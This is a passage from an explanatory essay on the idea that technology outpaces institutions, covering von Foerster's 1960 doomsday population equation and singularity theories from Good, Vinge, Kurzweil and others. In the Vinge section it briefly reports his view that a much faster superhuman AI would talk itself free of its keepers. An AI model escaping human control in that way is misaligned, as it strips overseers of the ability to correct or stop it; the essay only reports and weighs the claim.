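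Partial evidence can be enough to act on. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. The companies had decided in advance how much doubt would justify precautions, so they could act without first showing that the danger was real. This removes some of the delay in L. These commitments were voluntary, however, and outsiders have had little opportunity to check whether the companies keep them.

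### The time that deliberation takes

If each of a parliament's 600 members speaks for five minutes, the debate takes 50 hours, and better computers do not shorten it. Stock exchanges, by contrast, match trades in millionths of a second. Two theorists of "social acceleration" based their accounts of political slowness on such differences.

The American political theorist William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argued that under the traditional separation of powers, courts judge past events, legislatures make general rules for the future, and the executive deals with the present. Legislatures are slow by design, because many people with different interests have to hear each other out. When economic and social life speeds up, general rules go out of date sooner and more situations seem to call for an immediate answer, so power shifts to the executive.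 Scheuerman worries less about government failing to act than about it acting quickly with too little democratic control.

The American bank rescue of 2008 fits this account well. The Treasury asked for $700 billion on 20 September, and Congress passed the law on 3 October. Congress moved that quickly largely by giving the Treasury Secretary wide discretion over the money. Anyone who cites such emergencies as proof that institutions are fast enough should say whether they would accept emergency government as normal.

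The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005), distinguished three processes: faster technology, faster social change (in jobs and families, for example), and a faster pace of daily life. Rosa argues that time-saving technology doesn't leave people with more time because the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. If writing a message takes half as long but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on messages.

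In Rosa's account, democracy suffers because it can't keep pace with the rest of society. Agreement takes longer to reach as society becomes more varied and its problems more complicated, while the time available for each decision shrinks. Politicians end up reacting to events instead of shaping them. This gives the bounded-adaptation premise a clearer basis than Toffler's physiology did, since listening to other people takes a minimum amount of time. But that minimum applies to a single discussion. Parliaments also work through committees, delegate technical questions and debate several bills in parallel, so the minimum doesn't show that their total output is near its limit.

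### From the pacing problem to the exponential gap

The American law professor Gary Marchant makes a similar complaint about legal procedure. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he writes that emerging technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, "if anything, slowing down". He argues that political deadlock holds up legislation, regulation has ossified, and court cases move slowly. As a result, some technologies are subject to outdated rules and others to no meaningful oversight.

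"Ossified" is a term from American administrative law. A federal agency that wants to issue an important rule generally has to publish a proposal, answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and defend the result in court. Each requirement has a good purpose, but together they can discourage an agency from making rules or revising old ones. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

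Jason and Susan Yackee, however, found only weak and mixed evidence of a general slowdown when they examined federal rules from 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). Agencies still issued many rules, often fairly quickly. The workplace standards may be an unusually bad case, and one agency's average cannot represent government as a whole.

Azeem Azhar brought the argument to a wider public in *Exponential* (2021). Azhar defines an exponential technology as one that improves by more than 10% a year at roughly constant cost for several decades, and includes computing, energy, biology and manufacturing. Azhar argues that an "exponential gap" opens between these technologies and companies, laws and social norms, which change only incrementally. One reason is that institutions exist partly to keep things stable, and past choices constrain later ones. Another is that people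 are bad at imagining compound growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people grossly underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate it by intuition.

The definition covers very different rates of improvement. A technology that improves 10% a year gets about twice as good during a seven-year rulemaking, and a well-written rule might survive that change. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computing power used in large AI training runs doubles in less than six months. Both count as exponential, so the label alone is little help in predicting how large the gap will be.

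The most far-reaching political conclusions come from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Consilience Project, an American group that publishes on civilisational risk. In talks and interviews since the late 2010s, he has argued that a society that combines rivalry with exponential technology eventually destroys itself. Companies and countries that hold back lose to those that don't, so each has reason to adopt a powerful technology before anyone understands its side effects. As the technology gets stronger and cheaper, more actors can do enormous damage. On this view, existing institutions are slow because their members compete with each other, and better procedures would not fix that.

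Schmachtenberger adds the problem of "sense-making", a society's ability to work out what is true well enough to act together. Companies and governments use information technology to capture attention and win arguments, so people lose shared facts just when they need them most. He expects either a series of catastrophes or a centralised power that is oppressive because it is strong enough to prevent them. He hopes for a "third attractor", a form of coordination that avoids both.

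Competition does explain why a company might release a product that its own staff would prefer to delay, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on AI developers. The claim that the combination must end in self-destruction goes much further, and eighty years of nuclear rivalry without nuclear war count somewhat against it. Schmachtenberger replies that only a few governments could build those weapons, while many people will have access to advanced AI and biotechnology. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on how widely each dangerous ability spreads, which nobody can predict from a growth curve. He also gives few details of the third attractor, so it is hard to judge whether such institutions could exist or how anyone would recognise them.

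### What the word "lag" leaves out

Marchant's collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, includes a chapter by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who has done more than most to question the picture of law trailing behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses argued that technological change creates legal problems of four specific kinds:

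- People may want a new rule for a new activity, such as a ban on human cloning.
- It may be unclear how existing law applies. Judges once had to decide who counts as the mother when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth.
- A rule may cover too much or too little, because its authors did not have the new activity in mind.
- A rule may become obsolete when its purpose disappears.

When a new technology raises none of these problems, existing law does not need to change. Fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses a letter or a chatbot, so the lack of a chatbot statute does not show that chatbots are unregulated. Counting the years until a legislature passes a law named after a technology will therefore overstate the lag.

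Courts can also extend old principles without waiting for a legislature. In 1916, when the car industry was only about twenty years old, New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. The principle stayed the same, he wrote, "but the things subject to the principle do change."

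Some apparent lags are disagreements. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search under the constitution, because the police had not entered the property. It reversed that position in 1967. The 1928 judges understood the technology but disagreed about whether the constitution protected places or private conversation, and a faster court would have reached the same disputed answer sooner. As with Ogburn's accident laws, calling the 39-year gap a lag assumes that the later position was right.

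Delay can also be useful, partly because early rules are often bad. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It did not exempt cars from those speed limits until 1896.

The other reason applies when a technology needs approval before anyone may sell it. In September 1960 a drug company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence of safety. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. A slow agency holds back a technology that needs prior approval, but leaves the public exposed if anyone may sell first and regulators respond later. People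 who infer runaway technology directly from slow institutions are assuming that sales come first. Governments can require approval first instead, although this also delays useful products.

These objections are strongest against the general claim that law always falls behind. They are weaker when a technology creates a harm that no existing principle covers, or when compensation afterward would be useless, unlike in Cardozo's case, where the driver survived to sue.

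### Has anyone measured a linear institution?

None of the writers from von Neumann to Schmachtenberger measured institutional adaptation and found it to be linear. Marchant thinks that law may be slowing down, which would not be linear change. Azhar's word is closer to "incremental", and the business writer Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), contrasted exponential technology with social, economic and legal systems that change "incrementally". Incremental change need not be linear, because the steps can differ in size and come at irregular intervals. Writers seem to have adopted "linear" mainly because it is the natural opposite of "exponential".

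There is no obvious unit for measuring how fast institutions adapt. The number of laws is a poor measure because one statute can matter more than a hundred others. The time taken to issue a rule shows how quickly an institution responded, but not whether the rule solved anything. Ogburn's method of dating when a need arose and when it was met comes closer, but it gives one number per problem rather than a curve over time.

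Government budgets change unevenly. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues compared yearly changes in government spending across several Western democracies. Most changes were tiny and a few were huge, with far more of both than a bell curve would produce. They argue that governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so most issues are neglected for years until pressure builds and policy changes suddenly. Budgets are only one part of what institutions do, but the spread of workmen's compensation laws across the American states followed the same pattern.

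If institutions adapt in jumps, the gap between them and technology grows while governments are focused on other things and can close quickly once they pay attention, rather than widening steadily as the slogan implies. What triggers a jump then matters more than how fast institutions move on average. In the past, the trigger was often an accident or a scandal. Learning this way is tolerable as long as people are still able to respond after the first disaster.

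## The population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

Henry Adams dated the end of thought by taking square roots of numbers of years. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois used data to date another runaway process in human history. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They wrote that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

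DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that, a month before that date, the world had about 8.3 billion people and demographers in dozens of countries were more worried about falling birth rates than about population growth. Few versions of the acceleration premise can be tested so cleanly. This one had an explicit equation, a long record behind it and a stated margin of error, and the outcome is now known.

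### More people, faster growth

Biologists normally assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly while food is plentiful, then compete for it, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, all of humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. If larger coalitions are better at finding food and avoiding danger, growth should speed up as the population rises.

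To express this, they let the growth rate depend on the population N:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K combines the other two constants, and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday". Their best fit was

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, a population twice as large grows almost twice as fast. In the general growth equation, B is very nearly 1, and each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years and the one after that about 17. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its equations give 0.503. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the population would have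 been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which put doomsday anywhere from spring 2021 to spring 2032. That margin covers only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the possibility that the curve is the wrong one or won't continue.

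### A fit that lasted into the 1990s

The curve typically passed within about 7% of the population estimates. The authors also calculated that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The date seemed to become more certain as evidence built up, and by 1960 the authors had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

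That 4% makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was, because it measures years rather than population growth. On the fitted curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between AD 1 and 1958, from about 95 million to 2.7 billion. It would then double infinitely many times in the few decades that remained, so the data covered nearly all of the time but very little of the growth.

The next table compares the formula with present-day estimates of world population.

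| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

For three decades, the real population was slightly ahead of a forecast that sounded absurd. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists several follow-ups in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993, halfway to doomsday. After that, its error grew very quickly.

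The close match in 1994 was partly luck. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, so it was 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, half the formula's rate. The population rose above the formula's figure by growing faster in the 1960s, but its growth then fell behind the formula's, and by 1994 the two totals were equal.

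Anyone who compared growth rates could therefore have seen the failure about fifteen years before it showed in the population totals. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. A quantity can stay on an accelerating curve for years after it has stopped accelerating, so a forecast of this kind should be checked against the latest growth rate as well as the latest total.

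### Why the acceleration stopped

The formula was bound to fail eventually, because people take time to reproduce. Few countries have ever recorded more than about 55 births a year per thousand people. Even if nobody died, a world with that birth rate would grow by 5.5% a year, and from 2009 the formula required more than that. Growth can't reach infinity if every step in a feedback loop takes some minimum time, a point Ord makes about AI systems that also applies to human reproduction.

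But growth never came near that biological limit. It slowed because of the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly. Later, often after several decades, couples have fewer children and growth slows. Worldwide, women had about five children each in the mid-1960s, about 2.7 in 2000 and slightly more than two today.

In the 1960 model, cooperation improves living conditions, and better conditions make the population grow faster. The first claim held up well, since food production per person rose while the population more than doubled. The second stopped being true as couples who were richer and better educated than their parents, and who could get contraceptives, mostly chose smaller families. Death rates kept falling as growth slowed, so hyperbolic population growth ended without famine, plague or other collapse.

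In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander drew a wider conclusion, that the singularity was "cancelled" around 1960. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for centuries, and the trend implied infinite output early in the twenty-first century. Alexander argued that this acceleration had depended on population growth, because more people have more ideas, and that economic growth stopped accelerating when population growth did. The acceleration could resume if AI can invent things, rather than only replace workers as tractors did on farms.

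The date is somewhat early for population, which grew faster than the 1960 formula predicted until the early 1970s. Population growth clearly did accelerate, and the acceleration later stopped. Whether the economy followed population as closely as Alexander thought depends on separate, much less certain data.

### New curves through the old data

As the date approached, several physicists fitted new equations to historical population data. They agree that hyperbolic growth is over but disagree about when it started and ended.

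Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a simple test. If N = C/(t₀ − t), then

1/N = (t₀ − t)/C

so a graph of one divided by the population should be a straight line that reaches zero at t₀. From about 1800 to 2000 the data do lie close to such a line, and it points to 2030. After 2000 they bend away from zero.

The same analysis undermines the claim that the pattern was two thousand years old. Yakovenko finds a much slower curve before about 1700, when the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. The slower curve gives about 190 million people for AD 1, twice the 1960 formula's figure. Estimates for ancient times are rough, but on this evidence the hyperbola that led to 2026 described only about three centuries of growth.

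Even with four more decades of data, the singularity date remained uncertain by at least twenty years. Yakovenko recounts that two other researchers, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as singularity years, using data up to 2000. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all fairly close to an exponent of 1, which gives a simple hyperbola.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak, by changing the formula to approximately

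N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the added 32² hardly matters, and the curve is almost the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the added term keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines. The curve is symmetrical, so the population would fall as steeply as it rose, to about 5.8 billion by 2062.

This forecast already looks doubtful. DeGeurin gives a population of 8.3 billion for October 2026, which is above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the United Nations figures. The United Nations expects the population to keep growing to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko adapted the formula from quantum physics, and nothing known about births and deaths requires the decline to mirror the rise.

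Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, take an equation from the physics of glass:

dN/dt = (N/τ)·e^(K·N)

Here τ sets the time scale, and K (a different constant from the one in the 1960 formula) determines how population size feeds back on growth. If K is zero, growth is exponential. As the population gets larger, its percentage growth rate falls if K is negative and rises if K is positive. For small positive values of K·N, the equation reduces approximately to von Foerster's. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), which uses the same equation, notes that this approximation fails near the singularity. With a positive K, however, the full equation also reaches infinity at a finite date.

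Zaccone and Trachenko can match the record only by switching K from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. They suggest that better education may have caused the change, but the equation doesn't predict it. In their two scenarios for the future, the population could explode as early as 2053 if growth with a positive K returned, or would halve by 2064 if a global crisis meant that the Earth could support only two billion people. The second result follows largely from the assumed limit of two billion. With a suitable K, the equation can describe every past period, but it can't predict when K will change again, and that information was also missing in 1960.

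These researchers date the end of hyperbolic growth differently, partly because they use different measures. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* examines relative growth rates and finds that the doomsday curve describes the first 290 years of the industrial era best, but that growth has departed from it over the last six decades. Yakovenko looks at population totals, which take longer to show a change, and puts the slowdown after 2000.

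### What the authors expected

Demographers objected to the paper almost at once. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers had taken it for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his co-authors answered that fertility and mortality might be enough to describe fruit flies but not people. They added that Coale could ask a physicist to explain the equations if he was still confused.

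Coale had dismissed the formula, but its totals stayed close to the actual population for the next thirty years. Still, the demographers were right to consider births and deaths separately. The 1960 formula combined them in a single growth rate, so it could not account for a change in how many children people wanted.

The authors did not expect the population to become infinite either. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe it would and was using the equation to get attention. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The authors mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the methods that others had proposed.

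Scholars still dispute how much credit this earns them. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast's successes and eventual failure in *Science* in 2026. Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had missed the irony of von Foerster's paper. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so extrapolating from their past will fail. Cohen is less generous, saying in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children."

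The paper supports a reading between these two. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and its last page discusses how to stop that growth. But the authors thought population control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and harder the longer people waited. They looked for a deliberate mechanism and did not foresee that families would bring about most of the slowdown themselves by having fewer children.

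The world has since come close to their target. Shendruk puts the global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. Some governments used pressure, most harshly China with its one-child policy, and researchers still disagree about how much voluntary family-planning programmes contributed. But fertility also fell steeply in countries where the state set no limit, such as Brazil, where it dropped from about six children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000.

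Worldwide, that change of habits took about 35 years to bring fertility most of the way down. That was soon enough because even at its fastest growth rate the population would have taken more than 30 years to double, so it only about doubled in that time.

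## The singularity as a break in history, 1958 to 2007

Two years before von Foerster and his colleagues published their doomsday date, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in a memorial article for his friend von Neumann, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

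Ulam gave no date or cause and did not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A hyperbola has a simpler kind of singularity, where the curve goes to infinity. If Ulam meant the term technically, it suggested unpredictability more than infinite growth. On the next page he wrote that von Neumann had thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War and had fortunately been wrong, perhaps because his view of history was too purely rational.

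### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for such a break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

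The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing prevents AI developers, human or artificial, from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a decision to stop could. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to emulate. The second relies on continuing improvements in computer technology, and the third on Good's intelligence explosion.

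The third premise can fail even if the first two are true. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving every time. Intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21% above its starting level. Good's reasoning shows that there could be a sequence of better machines, but not how much they would improve. More recently, Chan and colleagues try to quantify this through the returns to research effort in their model.

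Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not better. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the idea in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by those doing it. If AI systems did the work, the first doubling would take two calendar years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop any such process, though possibly at a level far above human ability.

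Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, partly from hardware trends, but he later abandoned the date and the method. Good was right about the likely design, though, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, which is almost the reverse of the current worry. But he said it would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

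### A point where models fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the break. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved so steadily that he expected success within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

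Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution: natural selection solves problems through the survival and death of animals, while people can solve them thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would create a world as different from ours as ours is from that of other animals. The analogy makes the threshold premise specific, but the evidence for it is a single earlier transition.

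Taken strictly, the claim that existing models will fail rules out confident predictions of either disaster or paradise. Vinge did not take it that strictly. He discussed human extinction and suggested that a world in which superhuman minds used human-like minds as components might be even worse.

He also doubted that anyone could keep control. A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would experience about 2,700 years in one of their days, so he thought it would talk itself free. He thought laws would fail too, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. That argument is about competition between states and companies, so it would apply even if technology advanced slowly.

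Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of such complex machines. The speed of single processors did stall around 2005, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers kept increasing total performance by putting more processors on each chip. The thirty-year period in his abstract ended in 2023, but his wider range runs until 2030. Whether his prediction can still come true by then depends largely on how much AI research AI systems can take over.

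### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the singularity to a general law of progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he argued that technological change is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

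*Reinventing humanity*, a later article by Kurzweil, shows where that figure comes from. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the twentieth century contains about 20 years of progress at the rate in the year 2000, and the twenty-first contains 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the figures are about 14 and 14,800. This difference matters much less than the lack of an agreed unit of progress, without which nobody can check whether the rate doubles.

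Kurzweil's computing data are much better. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he plotted the computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The shrinking doubling times are evidence of faster-than-exponential growth in one important quantity, but the pattern did not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics chips, the kind that AI developers mostly use.

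Even if the law held, it would not produce a mathematical singularity, because an exponentially rising growth rate gives the same kind of curve as Henry Adams's rule of squares, which never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's dates must therefore come from comparing computers with people. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings and a millionfold increase about twenty, so at one doubling a year, someone who thought a millionfold increase was enough of a break would date the singularity ten years earlier.

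The 2029 prediction is still open and has become much more plausible than it seemed in 2001. But it concerns a particular ability, so its success would not show that progress in general has followed one law since the origin of life.

### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's charts of milestones are meant to show that. They run from the origin of life to the personal computer, and plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. One version uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who combined thirteen sources, including himself, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Modis explains that the dates in the list are generally averages of several events that happened close together. They therefore depend on how someone grouped the events.

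Lists like these also favour recent events. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but the chance of a historian including one is inversely proportional to its age. The list would then contain about as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, or from 1,000 to 10,000. The gaps between events would shrink steadily towards the present, even though nothing had accelerated. A historian who compiled such a list in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900. This bias can't be the whole explanation, since the twentieth century plainly brought more inventions than any century of the Stone Age. But it makes the straight line weak evidence for how quickly change has accelerated.

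Modis became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he complained that Kurzweil and his followers do not define their terms precisely, verify their data or estimate their uncertainties. He also argued that natural growth usually follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which looks exponential at first. The following example compares an exponential curve with two S-curves that have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. All three start at 1 and at first roughly double each year.

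| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

The S-curves follow y = K/(1 + (K − 1)·2^(−t)), where K is the ceiling and t is the number of years. After five years, the columns differ by at most about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data, so someone with only those five years of data could not tell whether there was a ceiling.

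That also limits what Modis can conclude. The early data don't show how high the ceiling is, so knowing that growth must stop is little help in predicting when. A ceiling on AI far above human ability would be no protection. Growth can also continue when a new technology takes over from an old one that has reached its limit. *there will be no singularity extended* (Modis, 2011) accepts this, but expects periods of slow growth in between and no runaway trend before the middle of the century.

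Modis predicted in 2002 that the rate of change was about to start falling, and a logistic fit to his milestones put its peak around 1990. Twenty years later, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he had seen none of the new milestones an exponential trend would have produced in 2008, 2015 and 2018. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in fields such as AI and robotics. However, Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. If historians count the AI systems of the mid-2020s as one, it will have arrived later than the exponential trend implied but earlier than his S-curve did.

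### A singularity in population and share prices

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), came closer to a physical model of a break. They used estimates of world population and economic output for the past two thousand years, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, and several other share indices. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth gives a straight line, all of these curved upward. They first fitted

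N = A + B·(t₀ − t)^z

This is the 1960 doomsday formula with an added constant, A, and with B and z in place of K and −k. The date of the singularity is again t₀. The best fits put the singularity in 2078 for population and in 2067 or 2068 for the two main American share indices.

Johansen and Sornette thought the ups and downs around these curves might also contain information. They added a wave whose peaks get closer together by a constant ratio as t₀ approaches. They had used similar curves to describe share prices before market crashes. In their population fit the ratio was about 2.8, so a peak 280 years before the singularity would be followed by peaks 100 and 36 years before it. Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the best date for population to 2056. A similar but more complicated formula for the Dow gave 2053.

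Their headline date was 2052, give or take ten years. They got that margin by repeating the population fit with a few points added or removed at either end. Seven of the eight data sets roughly agreed, while the one that stopped in 1970 gave clearly different results. The margin does not cover the choice of formula, since the curves without waves gave dates outside it. Their second-best fit with a wave gave 2079, which is also outside the margin. The wave formula has seven adjustable constants, and they had few population estimates to fit it to. For the Dow, they discarded most of the fits because the constants fell outside ranges they had set in advance or were otherwise unreasonable.

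The agreement between population and share prices is also looser than it looks. The two curves share a critical date but behave differently there, because in the Dow formula the index stays finite and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

The Dow fit has already proved too high. It predicted 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, but the index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was around 50,000 early in 2026. As with the population formula, the error grew quickly as the curve steepened.

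Johansen and Sornette took the date as the sign of a "fundamental and abrupt change of regime similar to what occurs in phase transitions". They did not expect anything to become infinite, because real systems have friction and limited size, which smooth out a mathematical singularity. They therefore read the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as evidence that humanity had already entered the transition. The outcomes they considered possible ranged from a severe recession on a dying planet to a knowledge-based economy or a new burst of growth from settling other planets.

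This reading makes the theory hard to test, because both continued acceleration and the slowdown that happened instead would support it. Falling birth rates explain that slowdown without any critical date. The phase transition remains an analogy, because the curves measure growth over time and Johansen and Sornette name no physical or social condition with a critical value, such as the temperature at which water boils.

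Their explanation for why several quantities might accelerate together is more useful. With a fixed population, let A be the level of technology and K the stock of capital:

dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β

dK/dt = a·A^(1−α)·K^α

Here a and b are positive constants, and α is between 0 and 1. If capital stays fixed, technology reaches a singularity only if θ is above 1. But if better technology also produces more capital for research, the condition becomes θ + β > 1. With θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, neither loop alone would produce a singularity, but together they would. Anyone who studied technology or investment separately could therefore miss a runaway process. The equations show that such a process is possible, but finding out whether one is happening would require measuring θ and β.

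### Cities that have to innovate faster

The second model starts from measurements of cities. Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Geoffrey West and colleagues, in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), compared hundreds of cities, mainly in the United States, China and Europe. They found that many quantities Y vary with a city's population N roughly as

Y = Y₀·N^β

where Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β shows what to expect in a city twice as large.

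| Quantity | Exponent β | Expected amount in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 2.4 times |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 2.2 times |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 2.2 times |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 1.7 times |

Larger cities need less infrastructure per person and produce more wealth, inventions and crime. People even walk faster in them.

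To turn this into a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city uses its resources either to maintain its residents, at a cost of R each per year, or to add new ones, at a cost of E each. That gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

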